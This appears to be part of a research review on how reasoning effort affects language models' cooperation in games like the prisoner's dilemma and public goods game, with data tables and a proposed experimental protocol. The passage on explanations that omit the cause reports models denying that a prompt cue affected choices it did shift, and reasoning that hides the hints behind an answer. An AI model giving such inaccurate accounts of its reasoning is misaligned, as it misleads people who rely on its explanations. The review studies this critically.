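Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma between language models and classic programmed strategies. The chance that a match ended after each round was 10, 25 or 75 percent. With the payoffs they used, the grim-trigger condition requires at least a 50 percent chance of another round, so a selfish player has reason to cooperate under the two lower rates but not under the highest. In nearly 32,000 written explanations, the models often discussed how long the match might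 last and what strategy the opponent was using. Google's models adapted to the conditions, while OpenAI's kept cooperating even when it hurt their results.

Every model in these tournaments wrote an explanation before choosing, so there is no comparison with reasoning off. Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that the reasoning was integral to the decisions, but a model can reason about the right topics and still calculate badly. In one match with a 25 percent chance of ending after each round, Gemini defected, writing that it should maximise its points in the short term because the game might stop and its opponent seemed likely to defect. The opponent was Generous Tit for Tat, which copies the other player's last move but forgives one defection in ten. If Gemini had also defected in the round before, cooperating from then on would have earned it about 9 points on average, compared with about 6 for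 continuing to defect.

### When the models know which round is last

Affonso tells the players how many rounds each game will last, usually ten, so a selfish player has no reason to cooperate in the last one. The study includes three pairs of models, each with one model that uses thinking and one that doesn't, and in two of the pairs both models have the same weights. The table gives each model's average cooperation rate in ten cooperation games, and how often it cooperated in the round after its opponent cooperated or defected.

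| Model | Overall | After cooperation | After defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39.8% | 68.5% | 5.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, thinking | 39.3% | 67.9% | 3.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.5% | 54.0% | 11.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 26.5% | 50.1% | 6.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 31.0% | 54.8% | 8.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 (thinking) | 36.6% | 50.7% | 22.8% |

Neither of the same-weights pairs differs in overall cooperation by more than chance would produce. Thinking made both models a little less forgiving of defection, and the effect was clearer in Gemini. Affonso also reports that the thinking versions scored higher on games that test strategic depth, such as guessing a fraction of the average guess. These results suggest that thinking improved calculation but had little effect on cooperation.

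The differences may be small partly because the standard versions also wrote out text before they chose, so the design compares some reasoning with more reasoning. The labels "standard" and "thinking" are also unreliable outside the three pairs. Affonso lists Gemini 3.1 Pro as a model without thinking, although Google doesn't let users turn its thinking off.

In repeated play, DeepSeek R1 cooperated more than V3, whereas in Li and Shirado's one-shot games it never cooperated in either dilemma. A selfish player that calculates well could show the same reversal, but R1 didn't cooperate more often than V3 with partners who had just cooperated. Nearly all of its extra cooperation came after the partner had defected, when it cooperated more than twice as often as V3. Forgiving a defection can sometimes restore cooperation, but forgiving this often also makes a player easy to exploit. DeepSeek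 trained the two models separately, so the difference between them may have nothing to do with reasoning.

The last round is therefore the best measure of disposition in these data. Affonso gives round-by-round cooperation for nine models, seven of which appear here.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 58.9% | 58.9% |
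| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | 54.1% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.5% | 30.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 behaved almost identically in round 9. In round 10, the last round, Gemini 3 Pro defected every time, while Claude Opus 4.6 behaved as it had before. Gemini's cooperation was evidently strategic, and an average over all ten rounds would have hidden that. GPT-4.1, which has no thinking mode, also stopped cooperating at the end, so a model can treat the last round differently without long reasoning.

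Affonso suggests that the newer Claude models value cooperation for its own sake, but notes that they may simply not be inclined to reason backwards from the last round. The results fit a rule of copying the partner quite well. Over all rounds, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 93 percent of the time after its partner had cooperated and 4.5 percent of the time after a defection. A player that kept copying its partner in round 10 would show no drop in cooperation at the end, whether or not it cared what the partner earned. Claude's opponents were programmed strategies, some of which always defect, and this accounts for much of the fall in cooperation after round 1. Sorting the last-round choices by the partner's previous move would show whether Claude ever cooperated in that round with a partner that had just defected.

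The published table leaves out the thinking pairs. According to a figure caption, Claude Haiku 4.5 with thinking cooperated more than 55 percent of the time through round 9 and then declined, but these rates can't come from the same set of games as its 39 percent average, and the caption has no matching description of the version without thinking. Comparing the two versions in round 10 would be the most direct test of disposition in the dataset. If thinking only improves calculation, a model with little concern for others should cooperate as much as before in the early rounds and defect more at the end. If thinking weakens concern for others, a model that cooperates in the last round for its partner's sake with thinking off should stop doing so with thinking on. Affonso has released every choice, so the comparison requires no new games.

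## What else changes when the effort setting changes

Comparing a model with itself at two effort settings rules out differences in training, but the settings may not differ only in how much the model calculates. Changing the setting may not change the amount of reasoning. It may also change other things, such as how often the model makes mistakes and which details of the prompt it responds to. Either problem can make better calculation look like a change in disposition, or hide a real change in disposition.

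### Requested and actual reasoning

In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) tested whether more reasoning makes models less prone to six biases that psychologists have documented in people. One is anchoring, in which an estimate moves towards a number mentioned in passing. Kraishan took 30 management scenarios from an existing benchmark, five for each bias. Each scenario had two versions that differed only in a detail that shouldn't affect the answer. The bias score is the difference between a model's average answers to the two versions, as a share of the answer scale. It is positive when the model's answers shift in the same direction as people's.

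Seven models answered each version ten times at every setting. For the four models that could reason at length, Kraishan requested thinking limits of 0, 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens. The table gives the average number of reasoning tokens they used per reply.

| Requested limit | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek R1 | Qwen3, thinking version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,188 | 1,074 |
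| 1,024 | 437 | 116 | 1,555 | 1,321 |
| 4,096 | 575 | 118 | 1,605 | 1,440 |
| 8,192 | 620 | 118 | 1,617 | 1,436 |

Claude stayed within the limits and well below the larger ones, so raising the limit eightfold increased its reasoning by only about 40 percent. GPT-5.1 reasoned the same amount at all three positive limits, because the service that relayed Kraishan's requests converts token limits into effort levels for OpenAI's models. The limits largely failed to constrain R1 and Qwen3. With a limit of zero, R1 used almost twice as many tokens as Claude did with a limit of 8,192.

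If an experimenter ran a public goods game this way, GPT-5.1 would not reason more heavily as the limit rose above 1,024 tokens. Its contributions would probably stay flat from that point, and the experimenter might wrongly conclude that heavier reasoning leaves its disposition intact.

No model became reliably less biased as it reasoned more. For Claude, the only one whose reasoning Kraishan could really control, each doubling of reasoning tokens changed the size of the bias by 0.003, which is indistinguishable from zero. Anchoring moved answers by about 16 percent of the scale on average. Instructions for economic games often contain a worked example, and one in which everyone contributes 10 tokens could pull contributions towards 10 at every effort level, so experimenters should vary the figure. Telling the models to restate every number in the prompt reduced anchoring in all five scenarios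 that tested it, but only by 1.5 percent of the scale.

Kraishan related bias to the number of tokens models used rather than to their token limits. This works for Claude, whose token use followed the limit. But for R1 and Qwen3, much of the variation in token use came from the models themselves, so the approach is open to the same objection as studies of fast and slow human deciders.

### Effort levels as learned styles

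A low effort setting might only shorten the reasoning the model does at a high setting, or it might trigger a different style of responding that the model learned in training. In the second case, a difference in how much the model gives could come from the style and have little to do with calculation.

Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, ran the open models GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B at low, medium and high effort on six kinds of reasoning problem for which they also had human response times. On arithmetic, both models wrote almost the same amount at high effort as at low. On longer problems they wrote somewhat more at high effort, but the length of their reasoning varied far more between tasks than between effort levels. The models reasoned longest on the tasks that took people longest, with a correlation of about 0.89 at every effort level. Hu and Wang infer that the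 setting acts as an upper limit, and that training determines how a model distributes its reasoning across problems.

The second inference is indirect, since they didn't compare models trained in different ways. Their measurements still suggest a problem for experiments on cooperation. A game described in one paragraph may be more like the arithmetic problems than the long logic puzzles, in which case GPT-OSS would do about the same amount of reasoning at all three effort levels.

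Some developers train a model at several effort levels. The report on *BDH-CQ* (2026) describes a model that solves grid puzzles through internal steps instead of written text. Its developers varied the amount of internal reasoning during training so that users could choose a level later. The model solved 21 percent of puzzles at low effort, 27 percent at medium and 29.5 percent at high. A chat model trained at several levels in this way could learn a different manner at each one. BDH-CQ can't be used to test this, because it doesn't hold conversations.

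Users of commercial models know even less about what an effort level does. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) compares effort levels in eight models on four benchmarks and recommends that providers specify what each level controls, including the model's behaviour and its token budget.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect the effort setting to change the kind of reasoning as well as the amount. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) models human decision-making on language models. In its account, one network produces both quick and slow judgments, and the slow ones involve a longer chain of thought. It treats deliberation as a learned habit and holds that a community's conventions determine what counts as a good reason. If language models work like this, asking one to think carefully leads it to write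 as careful analysts do rather than to calculate neutrally, and analysts of the prisoner's dilemma usually assume self-interest.

Li and Shirado's experiment fits one part of the theory less well. Leibo and colleagues argue that norms stored in the network's weights are very hard to override by reasoning, and a habit of cooperating without written reasoning should be one of these norms. But GPT-4o's contributions in the experiment fell from 96 percent to about a third after a few reasoning steps. Either its cooperation was never a norm of this kind, or the theory doesn't apply to language models.

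Experimenters can separate the effect of the effort setting from the effect of the reasoning's content on an open model, where they can edit the reasoning. They would save the reasoning that the model writes at low and at high effort, insert each text into runs at both settings, and ask for a choice. If the choices follow the inserted text, its content matters. If they follow the setting regardless of the text, the setting has its own effect. This isn't possible with most commercial models because their developers don't return the raw reasoning.

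### Solving the game without writing anything

A model still calculates with reasoning turned off, because it processes the prompt through many layers before it produces a word. If a strong model can find the dominant strategy while doing so, a comparison of the same weights with reasoning on and off may involve almost equal calculation in both conditions.

*How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, by Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, offers some evidence of this. Two copies of a model played 50 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, either answering directly, reasoning step by step, or reasoning privately on a scratchpad. The paper reports how far play was from the equilibrium of mutual defection, and these distances convert to approximate cooperation rates if both copies cooperated equally often.

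| Model | Direct answer | Step by step | Private scratchpad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 2% | 2% | 22% |
| Llama-3-70B | 100% | 0% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 100% | 22% | 42% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 15% | 67% |

Larger models may lean towards defection before they write anything, even though they seem to arrive at it only by writing. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos used a technique that converts a model's internal state after each layer into a provisional answer. In Llama-3-8B, the provisional answer favoured defection through the first 24 of 32 layers. The probability of cooperating then rose to 95 percent near the end, and the last layer cut it to 39 percent. In Llama-3-70B, the last layers cut it only to 82 percent, so the model cooperated. One interpretation is that the larger model already leaned towards defection, but a late rise in the probability of cooperating overrode this. If so,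 step-by-step reasoning would remove the override rather than supply a missing calculation.

Their other results weaken this reading. The surge disappeared when neutral labels replaced "Cooperate" and "Defect", so the early lean towards defection could also be an association with those words or with the familiar game. The models also could not generally solve games without writing out their reasoning. On 48 games with random payoffs and neutral labels, Qwen2.5-72B came close to an equilibrium in 42 percent, Qwen2.5-32B in 17 percent, Llama-3-8B in 8 percent and Llama-3-70B in none.

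Newer models may be able to work out a good strategy with reasoning turned off. In *CoopEval*, Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning off nearly always defected in one-shot games and still earned well in repeated ones. If more effort leaves such a model's cooperation unchanged, we learn little, since the model may have already worked out the strategy without it.

Experimenters should therefore use games that the model can't solve without written reasoning, with unfamiliar payoffs and neutral labels, or with a dominant contribution in the middle of the range. They should also ask the model at each effort level which choice gives it the highest payoff. If its accuracy doesn't rise with effort, the experiment hasn't varied strategic calculation, even if the model used more tokens.

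### Cues in the prompt

Reasoning changes how strongly models respond to parts of the prompt that have nothing to do with payoffs. Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, using decisions about which of two groups to save from death, questions from a test of social bias, and everyday dilemmas. Models answered each question without a cue, with a cue favouring one option, and with the same cue favouring the other. The seven cues included a preference stated by the user, an emotional appeal, a role to play, and three examples in which someone had already chosen one of the options. The researchers tested five model families with reasoning off and with it on, mostly at low effort.

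A cue shifted choices by 15.0 percentage points on average in the rescue decisions, 17.7 in the bias questions and 12.3 in the dilemmas. Running the same prompt twice without a cue produced differences of only 1.1 to 2.5 points, so chance explains very little of these shifts.

Turning reasoning on weakened the effect of the user's preference, the emotional appeal and the role by an average of 65 percent in the rescue decisions and by 5 to 26 percent in the bias questions. It more than tripled the effect of the examples in both. In their reasoning text, models tended to dismiss social pressure on principle but treated the examples as evidence of a hidden rule they were meant to follow, which may explain the difference.

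Prompts for economic games contain cues of both kinds. If the instructions call the players a team, or describe the model as a helpful assistant, those words may raise contributions with reasoning off but lose that effect with reasoning on. Contributions would then fall even if the model's calculation and its weight on others stayed the same. In a repeated game, the record of earlier rounds resembles a list of examples, and a reasoning model may take it as showing how it should play. Nobody has shown that either effect occurs in these games, but the audit can be used to test for them. Experimenters can give some prompts a sentence that favours contributing and others the opposite sentence, then compare how much contributions shift at each effort level.

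### Explanations that omit the cause

Cues in the audit sometimes moved choices in the opposite direction, in 17.7 percent of the significant effects in the rescue decisions and 10.5 percent in the bias questions. Blandfort and colleagues then asked models whether anything in the prompt had tried to influence them and whether it had worked. In 78 percent of trials from these cases, the model identified the cue and denied that it had affected the choice.

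The figure overstates how often models misreport. A cue that moves 20 choices in 100 leaves the other 80 as they would have been, so many of the denials may be true. Models also differed, and DeepSeek answered in 92 percent of a small set of such trials that the cue had pushed it the other way. The denials also came after the choice, so they are not direct evidence about the reasoning before it.

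Kraishan cites more direct evidence from Chen and colleagues, who planted hints in questions and found that reasoning models usually didn't mention the hints that changed their answers. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) reports that when researchers pushed models' internal activity strongly towards or away from altruism, the models' stated reasoning sometimes didn't match their final choice.

How often a model writes about self-interest is therefore weak evidence that self-interest drove its choices. The better test is to edit the text, for instance by deleting the step that introduces a selfish aim, and see whether the choice changes.

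### Fewer mistakes at higher effort

More reasoning can also raise or lower cooperation by removing errors. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, by de Melo and colleagues, used a harmony game to look for such errors. In each of 20 rounds, two players each chose a green or a blue project. Each earned 8 points if both chose green, 7 if they chose differently, and 3 if both chose blue. A player earned more by choosing green, whatever the other player chose.

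This version isolates mistakes better than a harmony version of the public goods game would, because the two players always earn the same amount. Even a player who wants to outscore its partner gains nothing by choosing blue.

Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o chose green only about 60 percent of the time. They often copied what their partner had done. Claude 3.5 wrote that choosing blue would guarantee it at least 7 points, but that choice could earn as little as 3. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 chose green every time.

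The comparison is between model generations, so the improvement may not come from reasoning at test time. De Melo and colleagues checked this by setting the newer models to minimum effort and running each once in all 18 conditions. The models again chose green throughout, except that Claude defected in round 5 of one game to pressure a partner who kept choosing blue. GPT-5.2 made a small mistake in its explanation, writing that green was at least as good as blue in every case when it was strictly better. The newer models had evidently learned most of what they needed in training. De Melo and colleagues call for a test that varies thinking over several levels within one model. Such a test would need a harder game.

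The experimenters first quizzed every model on the rules, the players' anonymity, the meaning of reputations and how the game matched players. All the models answered perfectly, including the older ones that then failed to choose green in about 40 percent of cases. Such a quiz is evidently too easy to test comprehension well, and a better one would ask which choice earns the model the most.

Effort can make a much larger difference to competence in harder tasks. In *SANZARU*, Li, An and Du (2026) had three copies of a model work together to defuse a simulated bomb. One copy could see the bomb but not hear, one had the manual but could communicate only through gestures, and one could cut the wires but not see. They had to invent a gesture code and pass the answer along before time ran out. Li, An and Du tested Qwen-3.8-Flash at three levels of thinking, with 216 attempts at each.

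| Thinking | Bomb defused | Ran out of time | Wrong action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 44 (20.4%) | 75 | 97 |
| Up to 4,096 tokens | 66 (30.6%) | 41 | 109 |
| Unlimited | 129 (59.7%) | 60 | 27 |

All three copies had the same goal, so differences in generosity can't explain the rise in the team's success rate. Yet an experimenter who recorded only whether the team succeeded might report that cooperation had tripled.

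Limited thinking mainly helped teams act in time. Among teams that didn't run out of time, 69 percent took a wrong action with thinking off, 62 percent with limited thinking, and 17 percent with unlimited thinking. An experiment with only two effort levels would have missed this pattern. Similarly, a model might need a certain amount of reasoning to understand a social dilemma, and below that amount extra reasoning may only make it more decisive.

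More effort doesn't always mean fewer mistakes. *CaveBench* (2026) compares low and high effort on the same 200 questions about physical systems. OpenAI's Sol improved from 59.5 percent at low effort to 74.0 percent at high effort, but Gemini fell from 15.5 to 8.0 percent. Experimenters therefore have to measure how well a model understands the game at each effort level, since they can't assume it understands best at the high setting.

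### Changing generosity while reasoning stays fixed

Experimenters can also adjust a model's internal activity to make it more or less generous while it does the same amount of reasoning. They then don't have to hope that generosity stays constant as reasoning varies.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, gave the open model Llama-3.1-8B a dictator game with two prompts that differed in a single word, calling the decision maker either generous or selfish. The model gave away 49.1 percent of the money under the generous prompt, 22.1 percent under the selfish prompt and 46.4 percent under a neutral one. The researchers used the difference in the model's internal activity between the generous and selfish prompts to build a *steering vector*, a fixed adjustment that they could add to or subtract from its activity during any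 task. They read each choice from the probabilities the model gave to its next token, so it wrote no reasoning.

The vector also affected games other than the one it came from. In a trust game, the model invested 16.4 percent of its endowment without steering, 43.2 percent with the vector added and 2.8 percent with it subtracted. Contributions in a public goods game also rose and fell with the vector. As a check, Zhang and colleagues applied it to three short reasoning puzzles with numerical answers, and the answers barely changed. This suggests that generosity can change a lot without a change in reasoning effort.

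The vector may change more than the weight the model puts on others' earnings. It also raised the smallest offer the model would accept in an ultimatum game. A player who cared more about its partner's earnings would accept lower offers, so the vector may be strengthening a preference for equal shares. How much a player invests in a trust game also depends on how much it expects to get back, so a vector that made the model more optimistic would raise investment too.

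Another result complicates the attempt to separate generosity from calculation. Zhang and colleagues sorted the internal features behind the vector by whether they were more active on maths and logic problems or on quick judgments, such as whether a sentence is positive. Replacing the maths and logic features with their values from the selfish prompt lowered giving by 10.3 points, while doing the same to the other group lowered it by 1.0 point. The labels are rough, but the difference suggests that generosity in this model partly depends on components that multi-step reasoning also uses, so longer reasoning might change generosity directly.

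Two other studies steered models in a similar way. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, a vector for altruism raised the average dictator gift from $15 to as much as $55. Steering in the opposite direction had smaller, less regular effects, so the researchers suggest that altruism and selfishness may not be opposite ends of one internal scale. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos adjusted a single internal direction in Llama-3-8B and moved its choice in the prisoner's dilemma smoothly from certain defection to near-certain cooperation.

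Crossing steering with reasoning effort would give a sharper test than either alone. Suppose that steering of strength *s* raises the weight on others from *w*₀ to *w*₀ + *ks*. A player contributes half the time when its weight equals the threshold *w*\*, which happens at

$$s^* = \frac{w^* - w_0}{k}$$

Choice precision doesn't appear in this formula. If reasoning only makes choices more precise, the switch to contributing should be sharper at high effort but happen at the same steering strength. If reasoning lowers the weight the model gives to others, the model will need stronger steering before it contributes half the time. A fixed rule such as "cooperate when possible" could also move the switching point, so the experiment needs a way to measure such rules.

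### A protocol

Changing the payoffs can separate all three quantities without access to the model's internals. An experimenter can set the giver's return separately from the return to the other players, as Goeree and colleagues did with students. Let each contributed point return *a* points to the giver and *c* points to each of the other *N* − 1 players, and let *E* be the endowment, which the model contributes in full or not at all. Then

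$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = b + \lambda E\left[(a-1) + w(N-1)c\right]$$

where *P* is the probability of contributing and *b* is a fixed tendency to contribute whatever the payoffs are. A logistic regression of choices on *a* and on (*N* − 1)*c* gives two slopes. The slope on *a* is λ*E*, and the slope on (*N* − 1)*c* divided by the slope on *a* is *w*. If the slopes were 8 and 2, for example, the weight on others would be 0.25. Adding the slope on *a* to the regression's constant gives *b*. Running the regression at each effort level shows which of the three has changed.

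Three games would cover the main explanations.

| Game | Versions | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot public goods game, four players | 24 payoff sets | Estimate *w*, λ and *b* |
| Dictator game | Each point given is worth 0.5, 1 or 3 points to the recipient | Separate concern for the recipient from a rule of equal division |
| Prisoner's dilemma, ten rounds | The prompt states the partner's rule and the last round | Separate strategic cooperation from cooperation that earns nothing back |

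The 24 payoff sets could combine six values of *a* (0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.4) with four values of *c* (0, 0.25, 0.5 and 1). When *a* is above 1, the game is a harmony game. When *a* is below 1 and *c* is 0, contributing destroys points and helps nobody, so a model that still contributes is making a mistake or following a habit. A pilot should check that choices vary across the payoff sets, because the regression has no variation to explain if a model always contributes or never does.

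The prompt should say that the game happens once and that the other players have already chosen. It should also state how many of them contributed, and the experimenter should vary this number. The model then doesn't need to guess what the others did, and its choice can't be evidence about theirs. One version should state no aim, another should ask the model to earn as much as it can for itself, and a third as much as it can for the group. If higher effort lowers contributions only when the prompt states no aim, reasoning is probably supplying one.

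The experimenter should test each model at three or more effort levels, including one with reasoning off if the developer allows it. Before the main experiment, the experimenter should run about 20 trials at each level, compare the average number of reasoning tokens, and treat levels with nearly equal averages as one. The output limit should leave separate room for the answer, because Kraishan's pilot showed that long reasoning could otherwise cut it off. The analysis should keep every trial under its assigned level and report how many trials gave no valid choice.

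The two options need neutral names, and the experimenter should swap their letters and their order, which gives four versions of each prompt. In separate conversations at the same effort level, the model should calculate its own payoff for several combinations of choices, then say which choice pays it most and which pays the group most. It should also predict the partner's next move in the repeated game. When De Melo and colleagues asked for such predictions, GPT-5.2 often expected its generous partners to cooperate in the last round and yet defected against them in all 90 games, so pessimism about the partner doesn't explain its choice. Claude 4.6 Sonnet cooperated with them in all 90.

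Running each payoff set four times in each of the four label versions gives 384 choices per effort level. If the choices are independent, that is about enough to detect a fall in contributions from 50 to 40 percent four times in five. With 100 choices, the fall would have to be about 20 points to be detected as often. Varying the prompts matters as much as the number of choices. Kraishan made 12,350 calls but used only five scenarios per bias. Three of the biases ran opposite to the human pattern in all seven models, but the study couldn't confirm this with so few scenarios. Using several wordings of the game across the repetitions would avoid this weakness.

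In the repeated game, each full game counts as one observation. Liu and colleagues found standard deviations of up to 47 points between runs of the same condition. At 47 points, the standard error is 27 points with three runs and about 9 with 30. The experimenter should run all effort levels in random order over the same few days, since a developer can update a model without changing its name. The experimenter should also run one level twice to measure how much results vary when nothing has changed.
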